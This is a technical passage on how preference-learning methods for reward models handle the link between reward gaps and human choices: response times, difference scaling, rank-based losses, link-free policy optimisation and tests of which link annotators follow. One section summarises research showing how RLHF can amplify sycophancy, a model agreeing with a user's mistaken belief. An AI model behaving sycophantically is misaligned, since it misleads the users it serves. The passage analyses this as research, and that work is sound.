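The usual choice is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. It describes a decision between A and B in four steps.

1. The annotator keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. Positive totals favor A and negative totals favor B.
2. Evidence arrives continuously. On average it adds v per unit of time, where v is the gap in value, but random noise moves the total up and down as well.
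3. The annotator chooses A if the total reaches b and B if it reaches −b. The boundary, b, is the amount of evidence the annotator wants before deciding.
4. The recorded response time is the time this takes plus any time spent on reading the options and pressing a button.

If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv), or b² when v is zero

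The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2bv. Decisions take longest near indifference, where only noise moves the total toward a boundary.

If we score each choice as +1 for A and −1 for B, the mean choice is A's share minus B's share. In the table, b is 1.

| v | Gap on the logistic scale | A chosen | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Mean choice divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
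| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.9999 | 0.20 | 5 |

The last column recovers v exactly. Noise averages out to zero, so the average total at the moment of choice is v times the average time. That total is always b or −b, so its average is also b times the mean choice. Setting the two equal gives

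v / b = mean choice / mean time

Suppose 100 annotators all prefer A to B, taking 0.33 time units on average, and all prefer C to D, taking 0.20. The logistic link gives an infinite gap for both pairs. The ratio gives 3 for A over B and 5 for C over D.

The ratio can also correct for position bias. Suppose an annotator's total starts halfway to the boundary for whichever answer comes first, so they pick the first of two equally good answers 75% of the time. With v at 1.5 and the order shuffled, the better answer wins 89% of the time, and a plain logistic fit gives a gap of 2 instead of 3. The ratio is still 1.5, because the starting offsets average to zero. Echenique and colleagues prove that this holds for any random starting point that averages to zero.

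Differences in caution are harder to handle. When v is 0.5, an annotator with a boundary of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time and takes 0.92 time units, while an annotator with a boundary of 2 picks it 88% of the time and takes 3.0. The ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though the gap is the same. If b is constant, it changes only the unit of reward. A researcher can also work out v and b separately, because choices alone give b times v and the ratio gives v divided by b.

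The drift-diffusion model therefore still relies on a link. In its simplest form it implies the logistic link, and it adds assumptions about how people reach a decision.

### From timed choices to a reward model

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used the ratio in a system that chooses its own questions as it learns. The system asks each question several times and averages the choices and response times. The times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

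Most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair, which leaves nothing to average. Echenique and colleagues solve this with a loss that works on single judgments:

loss = ½ × t × g² − z × g

Here t is the response time, z is the choice (+1 or −1), and g is the model's prediction for v/b. For one judgment, the loss is smallest when g equals z/t. Across many similar judgments, it is smallest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean response time.

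Echenique and colleagues tested the method on human response times from an earlier experiment by Amasino and colleagues. In that experiment, 100 people each made about 141 choices between some money now and $10 later. Echenique and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. Models trained on choices and response times got 6.3% of predictions wrong, compared with 7.5% for models trained on choices alone, a difference of about one mistake in every 80 choices.

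The fit to the response times themselves was less impressive than it looks. About 95% of observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If people followed the fitted model exactly, roughly 80% would, so their times varied less than the model predicted. One possible reason is that the model didn't include the fairly constant time people took to read the screen and press a key.

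Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, calculate how precise the estimates are with and without decision times. When b is 1, their formulas imply that one timed judgment gives as much information as 1.2 untimed ones at a gap of 1 on the logistic scale, 3.3 at a gap of 3 and 34 at a gap of 6. The advantage grows because choices at large gaps are nearly unanimous and add little information, while decision times keep falling as the gap widens.

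Their method first estimates the average time for each kind of pair, then uses a loss designed so that small errors in this estimate barely affect the learned reward. In one experiment, a neural network supplied the true rewards for 2,000 comparisons. With b at 0.5, adding times to the choices reduced the mean squared error of the learned rewards from 13.1 to 9.3. With b at 2.5, it reduced the error from 20.2 to 10.1. The reward lost through wrong decisions fell by less, about 15% and 18%, because many errors in the size of the gap between two options' rewards don't change which option ranks higher.

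Sawarni and colleagues also used real images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset for training image generators. But they simulated both the choices and the response times, using an automatic image scorer for the rewards and the drift-diffusion model for the decisions. Their experiments show that the method works if people decide as the model describes, but provide no evidence that people decide that way.

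### Groups with mixed preferences

The ratio of mean choice to mean time can fail when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 3, measured as v. The average preference favors B by 0.6. But if b is 1, A wins 53% of the choices, and the ratio favors A by 0.1. The ratio weights each annotator's preference by the time they take, so those with the strongest preferences count least because they decide fastest.

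Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, correct this by giving fast choices more weight before averaging. They derive the only smooth weighting that gives the right average for every mix of preferences. When the boundary b is 1, a choice made in 0.2 time units gets a weight of 4, one made in 0.5 gets 1, and one made in 1 gets about 0.16. The method needs only one choice from each anonymous person, provided there are enough people. It estimates b from the fastest decisions, which become rarer as b rises.

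In simulations, the error of the logistic fit stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the new method kept falling. The researchers also tested the method on human response times from the same money experiment, with 13,793 choices from 98 participants. They pooled the choices without identifying who made each one and estimated the average weights that people put on money and delay. They compared only the direction of the two weights because the unit was unknown. With 5,000 choices, their estimate was about 4 degrees from the target direction, and the logistic fit was 6 to 7 degrees away. They had computed the target by fitting the logistic link to each person's choices, so the test partly depends on the link that response times are supposed to replace.

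The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If they don't, a hasty annotator looks like someone with strong preferences and gets more influence over the average. Echenique and colleagues show that in a group with different boundaries, their estimate of b approaches the lowest boundary, which belongs to the least cautious person.

Response times may also help a model adapt to someone new. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a network that infers a person's reward from examples of their choices, without retraining. They prove that a one-layer transformer given only choices stays biased for some people, however many examples it receives, and that adding response times removes the bias. This limit is partly due to the network, because under the paper's assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough of the same person's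 choices would recover the reward.

### Reading time, distraction and text length

Choosing between two sums of money takes little reading, but comparing two chatbot answers can take minutes of reading and only a few seconds of weighing them. Suppose two pairs of answers have the same gap, with a mean choice of 0.9 and a decision time of 5 seconds, but one pair takes 60 seconds to read and the other takes 120. If a researcher divides the mean choice by the total time, the gap for the longer pair looks about half as large.

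Subtracting the reading time would fix this if we knew it. Sawarni and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed reading time hardly affects their estimate, but reading times for text vary by much more than the time the decision takes. Echenique and colleagues can estimate a constant reading time from the data, but not yet one that varies unpredictably between people. For long texts, they suggest adding length to the features that determine v. But this would push choices toward one answer, whereas difficult reading should slow the choice whichever answer a person picks.

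People also form preferences as they read. An annotator who finds a false statement in the opening line may decide at once, but the same mistake in the last paragraph takes much longer to reach. The difference in time then reflects where the mistake is rather than how much it matters.

Interruptions can do as much damage. If 20 judgments take 30 seconds each and one annotator leaves for ten minutes, the mean time doubles and the estimated gap halves. Capping long times limits this error. Careless fast clicks are harder to detect, because in the drift-diffusion model a fast choice indicates a strong preference. Random clicks favor neither answer on average, but the weighting for mixed groups counts each one heavily, which adds noise.

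### Comparing two differences

A researcher can measure strength by asking people to compare differences, rather than inferring it from behavior. Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling* (2003). A person sees two pairs of stimuli, such as shades of a color, and says which pair differs more. The model gives each stimulus a scale value and assumes that the person compares the two differences with normally distributed error. The researcher then finds the scale values that make the recorded judgments most probable.

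These judgments can measure distances even when people never confuse the items. If a judge who always puts A over B and B over C also says that the two gaps are equally large, B must lie halfway between the others. With enough items, such judgments fix the whole scale apart from its zero and its unit. Researchers could also use the method to help settle the old dispute over Weber's law, by asking people whether 1,000 and 1,080 grams feel further apart than 100 and 108 grams do. If people said yes, that would count against Fechner's logarithmic law.

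The method still assumes a form for the noise, but that assumption matters less because the comparisons give direct information about distance. It also assumes that people's judgments of differences fit a single scale, which researchers can check. Suppose A, B and C are in order of value, and so are D, E and F. If A and B differ more than D and E, and B and C differ more than E and F, then A and C should differ more than D and F.

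In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to reward learning with "distinguishability queries". A person sees two pairs of behaviors, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then gives a preference only for that pair. This spares people the harder comparison and shows which preference is stronger. Their experiments are mostly on simulated control tasks, where they report faster learning.

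However, a comparison can be easy even when the gap is small, as the example of the bicycle with a bell showed. If annotators find a pair easy because one answer is a lightly corrected copy of the other, the learned reward will exaggerate small differences between similar answers. Asking "In which pair is the better answer better by more?" would avoid the problem in principle, but that question is harder, and people may still judge which comparison is easier instead.

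### Ranking comparisons within a group

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) obtains comparisons of gaps without asking for them. It ranks a set of choices from strongest to weakest, using response times or another sign of strength. The choices in each set must be reasonably alike, such as those made by one annotator, so that a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's.

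Suppose an annotator picks A over B in 4 seconds and C over D in 9. The target ranking is then the A–B gap, the C–D gap and zero. If the reward model gives these gaps as g₁ and g₂, the ranking has the probability

exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

Gaps of 2 and 1 give the ranking a probability of 49%, while gaps of 1 and 2 give it 22%. Training therefore favors a larger gap for the faster choice, and the zero at the end keeps both gaps positive. When a group has only one choice, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The method needs no formula for turning seconds into gaps, but it still uses a logistic rule for choices and a related rule for rankings.

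In simulations with up to 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to match it. The simulated annotators worked at very different speeds. When their choices followed the logistic link, ResponseRank predicted 81% of new choices correctly, compared with 77% for the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores response times, and 65% for a method that applied one response-time formula to everyone. Using response times without accounting for differences in speed was therefore less accurate than not using them.

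Kaufmann and colleagues then tried real response times from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The times gave no useful signal, even when they grouped choices by annotator and by text length. They suggest that the annotation task hid any relationship, because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices. This result is direct evidence about annotators and chatbot answers, but much less encouraging than the money experiment.

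Another signal, agreement among annotators, did work. Each MultiPref pair had four judgments, and ranking pairs by agreement raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched the Bradley-Terry model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement is itself a choice rate, so it isn't independent of the choices. But the method uses only the order of the rates, which is the same under any link that rises with the gap. Disagreement over taste is still a problem because it makes a pair look close.

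### Sliders and strength ratings

Annotators can also report strength directly, by choosing "slightly better" or "much better" or by moving a slider between the two answers. Nils Wilde and colleagues used a slider in 2021 to teach robots what people wanted. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* notes that such reports require a more complicated screen and more mental effort.

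People use such scales differently. For the same two pairs, one annotator might report strengths of 60 and 30 and another 10 and 5. Dividing each person's reports by their average would put these two on a common scale, but it would not help with a third annotator who reports 60 and 50, because that person spaces the numbers differently. It would also erase a real difference if one annotator happened to receive more closely matched pairs than another. Having everyone rate some of the same pairs would help separate differences in how people use the scale from differences in their preferences.

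Even one person's numbers may not be proportional to the gaps, as the debate over Stevens's magnitude estimation showed. Cutpoint models don't assume proportionality for labels such as "slightly better", but they need separate cutpoints for annotators who use the labels differently. ResponseRank can work from just the order of each person's ratings. When Kaufmann and colleagues did this with MultiPref's labels for slight and clear preferences, the benchmark score rose by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The labels had only two levels, so many choices could not be ranked against each other.

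### What takes the place of the link?

| Method | What people provide | Assumption in place of a known link | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting choices at each point in time | Many timed choices per pair | Larger differences produce faster choices | Gives the order only, and sometimes no verdict |
| Mean choice divided by mean time | Timed choices | Evidence accumulates as in the drift-diffusion model, with a constant boundary | Reading time, interruptions and mixed preferences |
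| Weighted times for mixed groups | As little as one timed choice per person | Everyone has the same boundary | Hasty people seem to have strong preferences |
| Difference scaling | Which of two gaps is larger | People judge gaps on one consistent scale | Comparing gaps is difficult |
| Distinguishability queries | Which of two pairs is easier, and a preference | Easier pairs have larger gaps | Similar answers are easy to compare |
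| ResponseRank | Choices and a sign of strength | The sign usually ranks gaps correctly within a group | The sign may contain no information |
| Sliders | A number for each preference | Numbers are proportional to gaps after adjustment for each person | People space the numbers differently |

Because these methods have different weaknesses, a developer could check one against another. If timed choices and direct comparisons of gaps both placed an answer halfway between two others, neither reading speed nor the way people use a slider could easily explain the agreement.

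## What does a wrong link do to the learned reward and policy?

If annotators choose at random on 10% of comparisons, a plain logistic fit estimates a true reward gap of 6 as 2.9. This error changes a policy trained with a drift penalty, because the size of the gap sets the odds of each answer. A program that only picks the higher-scoring of two answers is unaffected, because the gap is still positive.

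### When only the order matters

Under any symmetric link that rises with the reward gap, an answer has a higher reward than its rival exactly when people choose it more than half the time. A developer who could fit each pair separately would therefore find the same winners whether the link was logistic, normal or included lapses.

Some uses of a reward depend only on how it ranks the answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Changing the rewards of three answers from 1, 3 and 6 to 1, 2 and 2.5 would not change which one the program returns.

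Sun and colleagues call a learned reward order-consistent if it always ranks the truly better of two answers higher. They replace the logistic link with the weaker assumption that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the gap between the two answers is larger. Nobody can observe the true order, so training fits the reward to the annotators' labels instead.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly, based on how many labels it matches and how accurate the annotators are. For example, if a model matches 99.75% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees that the model ranks at least 75% of pairs correctly. It guarantees nothing unless the model matches more than 85% of the labels, so it doesn't cover data as noisy as InstructGPT's, where no model could match more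 than about 84% of the labels if the annotators erred independently.

Sun and colleagues also tested an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model, a classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. They trained both kinds of model on labels from an automatic reward model, with error rates from 5% to 38%, and used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers' performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated labels followed the logistic link, so the Bradley-Terry models did worse than the classifiers at the higher error rates even though their link was correct.

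### When answers share one reward function

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't fit each pair separately. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With a wrong link, this constraint can make the model rank answers in the wrong order even when every choice rate rises with the true gap.

Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 6, 5 and 0, and annotators again choose at random on 10% of comparisons. They compare A directly with C, and the logistic fit estimates a gap of 2.9. They compare B with C only indirectly, through a chain of neighboring answers that are each one unit apart. The fit estimates 0.89 for each of the five steps, which places B 4.4 above C and therefore 1.5 above A. Yet in a direct comparison, annotators would choose A over B 71% of the time. If the dataset included as many comparisons of A with B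 as of every other compared pair, the best fit would place A above B by about 0.7.

A balanced dataset prevents such reversals. When every answer is compared with every other equally often, the logistic fit ranks answers by their average win rate. Better answers have higher average win rates under any link that rises with the gap in quality, so the fit orders them correctly even with the wrong link. But preference datasets are far from balanced, because, as Sun and colleagues point out, each answer typically appears in only one comparison.

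For a leaderboard, which ranks a fixed set of language models, developers can estimate average win rates directly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for unbalanced data in two steps. A machine-learning model first predicts how people would vote on every pair for every prompt. The method then corrects these predictions with the recorded votes, giving more weight to votes on rarely compared pairs.

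The same method can estimate other scores, including gaps on the logistic scale that best match the choice rates. In simulations, a version that assumed the Bradley-Terry model estimated these gaps most accurately when the choices followed that model, but the version without that assumption was more accurate when they did not.

Frauen and colleagues also ranked 20 language models using Chatbot Arena votes on 32,980 prompts. Ranking by average win rate came closer to an earlier published ranking than ranking by logistic gaps did, although nobody knows the true order. The main weakness is that a few unusual votes can move the result when people rarely compare two models. If they compare a pair on only 1% of prompts, for example, the correction multiplies each of those votes by 100.

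### A reversal between two groups of answers

The logistic fit can also reverse the average gap between two groups of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example of this for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Answers a and b agree with the user, and answers c and d correct the mistake. The model writes a 10% of the time, b 50%, c 30% and d 10%. The table shows invented choice rates for each comparison between the groups.

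| Comparison | Agreeing answer chosen | Gap implied by the logistic link | Share of comparisons between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 41.4% | −0.35 | 12.5% |
| a and d | 12.6% | −1.94 | 4.2% |
| b and c | 35.6% | −0.59 | 62.5% |
| b and d | 98.0% | 3.89 | 20.8% |

The weighted average of the implied gaps favors the agreeing answers by 0.32. But when Shapira and colleagues fit one logistic reward to all the comparisons, the agreeing answers have an average reward 0.07 lower than the corrections.

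The positive average comes entirely from b's wins over d. To reproduce a win rate of 98%, the fit would have to put b 3.9 above d. But people also choose d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of rewards can satisfy all three. The best fit puts b only about 0.3 above d.

Because these choices form a cycle, no link that rises with the gap can fit them, including the normal link. The reversal comes from giving each answer a single number when no set of numbers can represent these preferences. A group can produce a cycle even when each member is consistent, as in the earlier example of three people with different rankings.

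It isn't obvious that the fitted reward has the wrong sign. Agreeing answers win only 48% of the comparisons between the groups, so a count of votes also favors the corrections. The 98% win rate has much more weight in an average of logistic gaps than in a count of votes.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a condition under which the sign can't reverse. Suppose all the choice rates between the groups, both observed and predicted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. Any average implied gap above 0.22 then keeps its sign. In the example, the predictions are off by 17 points on average and one rate is 98%, so the average implied gap would have to be almost 9 for this guarantee to apply.

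Changing the link can change which group of answers has the higher average reward, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose five of six agreeing answers each beat a correction 75% of the time, and the sixth loses to it 99.9% of the time. The first five are each 1 JND above the correction under both links. The sixth is 6.3 JNDs below it under the logistic link and 4.6 below it under the normal link. If all six are equally common, their average gap from the correction is −0.21 JNDs under the logistic link and +0.07 under the normal link. Both links give the same winner for every comparison, but the agreeing answers are better on average only under the normal link.

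The sign of this average affects what a policy learns. Shapira and colleagues prove that light training against a reward makes agreeing answers more common if they have a higher average reward than corrections. They also took prompts containing a user's mistake and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

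### How gap errors change a policy

When β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 1, a reward gap of 6 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the better answer by about 400. If lapses shrink the estimated gap to 2.9, the odds are multiplied by only about 18. When β is 0.5, the two factors are about 163,000 and 330.

If a fit halved every reward gap, halving β would fully correct for it. But lapses compress the gaps unevenly, and no value of β can undo that. The table shows an example with three answers, A, B and C, that the reference model writes equally often. Annotators compared A and B only with C, and chose at random 10% of the time.

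| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Policy from true reward, β = 1 | Policy from learned reward, β = 1 | Policy from learned reward, β = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.9 | 95% | 63% | 78% |
| B | 3 | 2.3 | 5% | 34% | 22% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The learned reward for B is almost as high as for A, so the policy writes B about a third of the time instead of a twentieth. Lowering β to 0.48 restores the odds of A over C, but the policy still writes B more than four times as often as it should. A developer who tuned β by checking how often the policy wrote bad answers might not notice this error.

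Overstated gaps cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example where a developer assumed too many lapses, a gap of 3 was estimated as 4.9. With β at 1, the policy would favor the better answer by 134 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. It would rarely write the second-best answer and would drift further from the reference model than the true reward justifies.

### Learning a policy without choosing a link

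*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) presents a method for training a policy with an unknown link. Instead of choosing β, the developer limits the policy's average drift from the reference model. The unit of reward then doesn't matter, because the developer can always rescale the policy to meet the limit. Rescaling requires only prompts, not further labels.

DPO assumes that the probability of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the policy's margin, which is how much the policy raises the log-odds of that answer relative to the reference model. Kallus assumes only that the probability is some increasing function of the margin, and that the best policy is among those that training can reach. Economists call this a single-index model because the two answers affect the choice only through one number.

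Choices can still guide training under this weaker assumption, because choice rates should rise with the margin. Margins must also add up across three or more answers, which usually determines their relative sizes. Kallus develops three methods based on these ideas.

**Fitting a monotone curve.** For a given policy, the program sorts all the comparisons by the policy's margin for the first answer and finds the never-decreasing curve that best fits the choices. Suppose that in five comparisons, in order of increasing margin, annotators rejected the first answer, chose it, rejected it, chose it and chose it. The choice rates are 0, 100%, 0, 100% and 100%. Because the rate falls from the second comparison to the third, the program averages those two, and the fitted rates are 0, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to make the recorded choices more probable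 under this curve and fitting the curve again. However, the curve consists of flat steps, so a small change in the policy often has no effect on the fit and gives little information about how to improve the policy.

**Kernel regression** produces a smooth curve. To predict the choice at a margin of 2, it averages the choices in other comparisons, giving the most weight to those with margins near 2. The curve doesn't have to rise, so a policy with every margin reversed would fit just as well. A final check on whether larger margins go with more wins identifies the right direction. The effect on the policy scales with the square of the error in the estimated curve, so cutting the error to a tenth cuts its effect to about a hundredth.

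**Ranking pairs of pairs.** This method looks at two comparisons at a time. In each, it takes the policy's margin for the answer that the annotator chose, which is negative if the policy favors the other answer. The aim is to make the sum of the two margins positive. If the policy disagrees with one of the two annotators, it should therefore be on the comparison with the smaller margin. This is a sensible aim under any symmetric, increasing link, because people make fewer errors at larger gaps. Since training can't follow the gradient of a simple count of successes, Kallus uses this loss in practice:

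loss = log(1 + exp(−s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two margins. The loss reintroduces a logistic curve, so Kallus's main guarantee for ranking doesn't directly apply to it.

Not knowing the link can greatly increase the data needed. For one class of very flexible policies, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data with kernel regression and about 4,000 times as much with exact ranking. For much simpler policies, either method needs about four times as much. Kallus proves that the error with the monotone curve eventually disappears, but not how quickly. These figures come from upper bounds on the error, so the methods may do better in practice.

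All three methods still assume that one curve applies to every pair, which the rectangle experiment contradicts. Kallus notes that if the noise can vary between pairs, the choices generally show which answer is better but not the relative sizes of the gaps, unless the reward has a very simple form.

### Tests with a link that is flat near zero

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices with a known reward. To make the link wrong for DPO, Kallus averaged two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. The averaged curve has the same shape as the pooled curve of an annotator with position bias, and it flattens near zero as the shift grows.

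The largest shift was extreme, equivalent to a position bias of 6, at which an annotator would pick the first of two equally good answers 99.8% of the time. The preference for the rightmost stockings in the earlier experiment corresponded to a bias of only about 1.4.

The first test had 10 possible actions in each situation and 1,000 simulated preferences, and Kallus repeated it 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the flat region grew, DPO's policies earned less reward. Ranking pairs of pairs also got worse, though it withstood small shifts better than DPO did. Kernel regression did best at every shift. The monotone curve gave lower rewards but was nearly unaffected by the shift.

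The second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. It wrote two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and an automatic reward model scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true reward and simulated a choice between the answers in each pair. Over four runs, the methods performed similarly when the link was logistic. DPO again got worse as the flat region grew, while the three new methods were less affected. This time, ranking pairs of pairs gave more stable results than the monotone curve or kernel regression.

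The two noisier methods also produced fitted curves that were sometimes too flat to give a useful gradient for training a language model. Kallus therefore mixed in 5% of a logistic curve, the link these methods were meant to replace.

Kallus presents the language-model test as a small demonstration, and four runs are too few for precise comparisons. The results show that a flat region near zero would harm DPO, but they provide no evidence that annotators' choices have one, because neither test used human choices.

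### Learning only from the direction of a preference

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating gaps at all. Their method improves a policy in small steps.

1. The program changes all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. The original and changed policies each perform the task, and judges say which result is better. The program may repeat this several times.
3. If the changed policy wins the majority of votes, the program moves the parameters in that direction. If it loses, the program moves them in the opposite direction.

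Because the size of the majority makes no difference, any increasing link that gives 50% at a gap of zero leads to the same expected direction, provided there are enough votes. The algorithm in Zhang and Ying's earlier paper instead inverts the link to estimate the gap between the two policies, and takes a larger step when the gap is larger. With a wrong link, it would still usually move in the right direction but by the wrong distance.

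They tested both algorithms on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 50 runs of each experiment. Simulated judges followed either a logistic link or a linear one, in which the choice rate rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. The methods that needed a link always assumed a logistic one. The table shows the final policies' average reward.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
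|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority direction only | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Earlier algorithm with gap sizes | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO with new comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

With the linear judge, the direction-only method's rewards fell by 3% and 2%, while the earlier algorithm's fell by 22% and 8%. The earlier algorithm was slightly better when its link was right, which suggests that the size of the gap is useful if the link is known. The reward-model method did so badly with both judges that its results are weak evidence about the link.

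Zhang and Ying attribute the other methods' losses to the wrong link. But the evolution strategy, which repeatedly keeps whichever policy the judge prefers, doesn't use a link either, and its reward rose by a third on HalfCheetah and fell by more than a fifth on Hopper. So the two judges must also differ in some other way that affects learning, such as how many errors they make, and this may explain some of the other changes in the table.

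The method requires new comparisons at every step, so it can't learn from an existing dataset. A majority can also favor the worse policy. For example, a robot that runs slightly faster in 90% of trials but crashes in the rest could win most comparisons while earning less on average. Zhang and Ying address this by having judges compare the average results of many trials, but they acknowledge that people may find this hard.

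The method also depends on the slope of the link at zero. Because each change to the policy is small, the two policies are usually almost equally good, and judges are near indifference. Zhang and Ying's bound on the remaining error has a term proportional to

1 / (√slope × N^¼)

where N is the number of votes at each step. Halving this term takes 16 times as many votes. A position bias of 4 reduces the slope from 25 percentage points per unit of gap to 1.8, so keeping the term unchanged would take about 200 times as many votes. If annotators have a true threshold, the slope is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. Larger changes to the policy would make the difference easier to judge, but they would also give a less accurate indication of which small change would improve it.

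## How could one find out which link annotators follow?

Methods that work without a known link need more data, so it would help to know which link annotators follow. This is hard to test because the gap in quality between two answers can't be observed. To plot how often annotators choose the better answer against that gap, researchers have to take the gap from a fitted reward, and fitting the reward already requires assuming a link.

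Suppose annotators prefer one answer to another 91% of the time. A logistic fit to that pair alone gives a gap of 2.3, and a normal fit to the same votes gives a gap of 1.3. If we plot the 91% against either gap, the point lies exactly on the curve used to calculate that gap, so each plot seems to confirm the link that produced it.

When a reward model learns from many pairs at once, the points can stray from the curve either because the link is wrong or because the network has scored the answers wrongly. Zhang and Ying write that recovering the true reward is "difficult, if not impossible" when the link is unknown. This is right if no two pairs share an answer, but when pairs do share answers, the gaps between the answers' rewards have to add up, which restricts the link.

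### A ruler made of answers

If annotators choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C under any link that rises with the gap. The gap from A to C is then two equal steps, and more answers can be added at the same spacing. Plotting the choice rates for answers one, two and three steps apart traces the link without assuming its shape.

The economist Gerard Debreu worked out in 1958 when such a scale exists. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates his two conditions. The main one, the quadruple condition, concerns any four options:

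P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D) exactly when P(A over C) ≥ P(B over D)

This follows from rearranging terms. If r(A) − r(B) is at least r(C) − r(D), then r(A) − r(C) is at least r(B) − r(D). The other condition, solvability, requires options at intermediate choice rates. For example, if A beats B at least 80% of the time and C at most 80%, A must beat some option exactly 80% of the time. If both conditions hold, each option can be given a value so that larger gaps in value always go with higher choice rates. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, add that these values are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

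Kallus uses the same idea for language models. Suppose two sets of gaps both explain the choices, and a rising function m converts one set into the other. Gaps must add up within each set, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) for all the gaps u and v in the data. The only rising functions with this property multiply by a constant, so the two sets differ only in their unit. The argument requires at least three answers per prompt and gaps of nearly every size.

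Many preference datasets can't distinguish between links because each answer appears in only one comparison. The gaps in strength between answers then don't have to add up across comparisons, so every link fits equally well. Chatbot Arena has a similar problem. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that for a given pair of models, over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once. The votes can test whether the models' average strengths add up, but they can't show how choices between two particular answers change with the gap between those answers.

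### What the links predict across two steps

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The table gives four predictions for A against C. The third link assumes random choices on 10% of comparisons. The fourth is nearly flat around zero and then climbs steeply:

P = ½σ(4(gap − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(gap + 1.5))

It gives 51% at a gap of 0.5, 56% at 1, 75% at 1.5 and 94% at 2.

| Link | A chosen over C | Judgments of A and C needed to tell the link from the logistic |
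|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 90.0% | – |
| Normal | 91.1% | 5,300 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 88.2% | 2,300 |
| Flat near zero | 99.9% | 36 |

The last column assumes that the first two rates are known, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Raising the chance of detection to 90% raises the first two counts to about 7,100 and 3,100.

A flat center takes few judgments to detect because each 75% step must reach past the flat stretch, so two steps go well past it. But the fourth link is an extreme case. The milder threshold described earlier, where annotators guess up to a gap of 1 and then follow the logistic curve, predicts 96% and takes about 150 judgments to detect.

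Telling the logistic link from the normal is much harder because the fitted models are usually very similar, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) notes. In a real study, the researcher would also have to estimate the first two rates, which raises the number of judgments needed to about 10,000 for each of the three pairs. For the link with lapses, the number would be nearly 5,000 per pair.

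A longer chain makes the links easier to tell apart. If annotators prefer each item to the next 75% of the time, then across three steps the logistic link predicts that they will prefer the first item to the last 96.4% of the time, the normal link 97.8%, and the link with lapses 92.9%. If the step rates are known, about 1,200 judgments of the first item against the last would be enough to distinguish the normal link from the logistic, and about 280 to detect the lapses.

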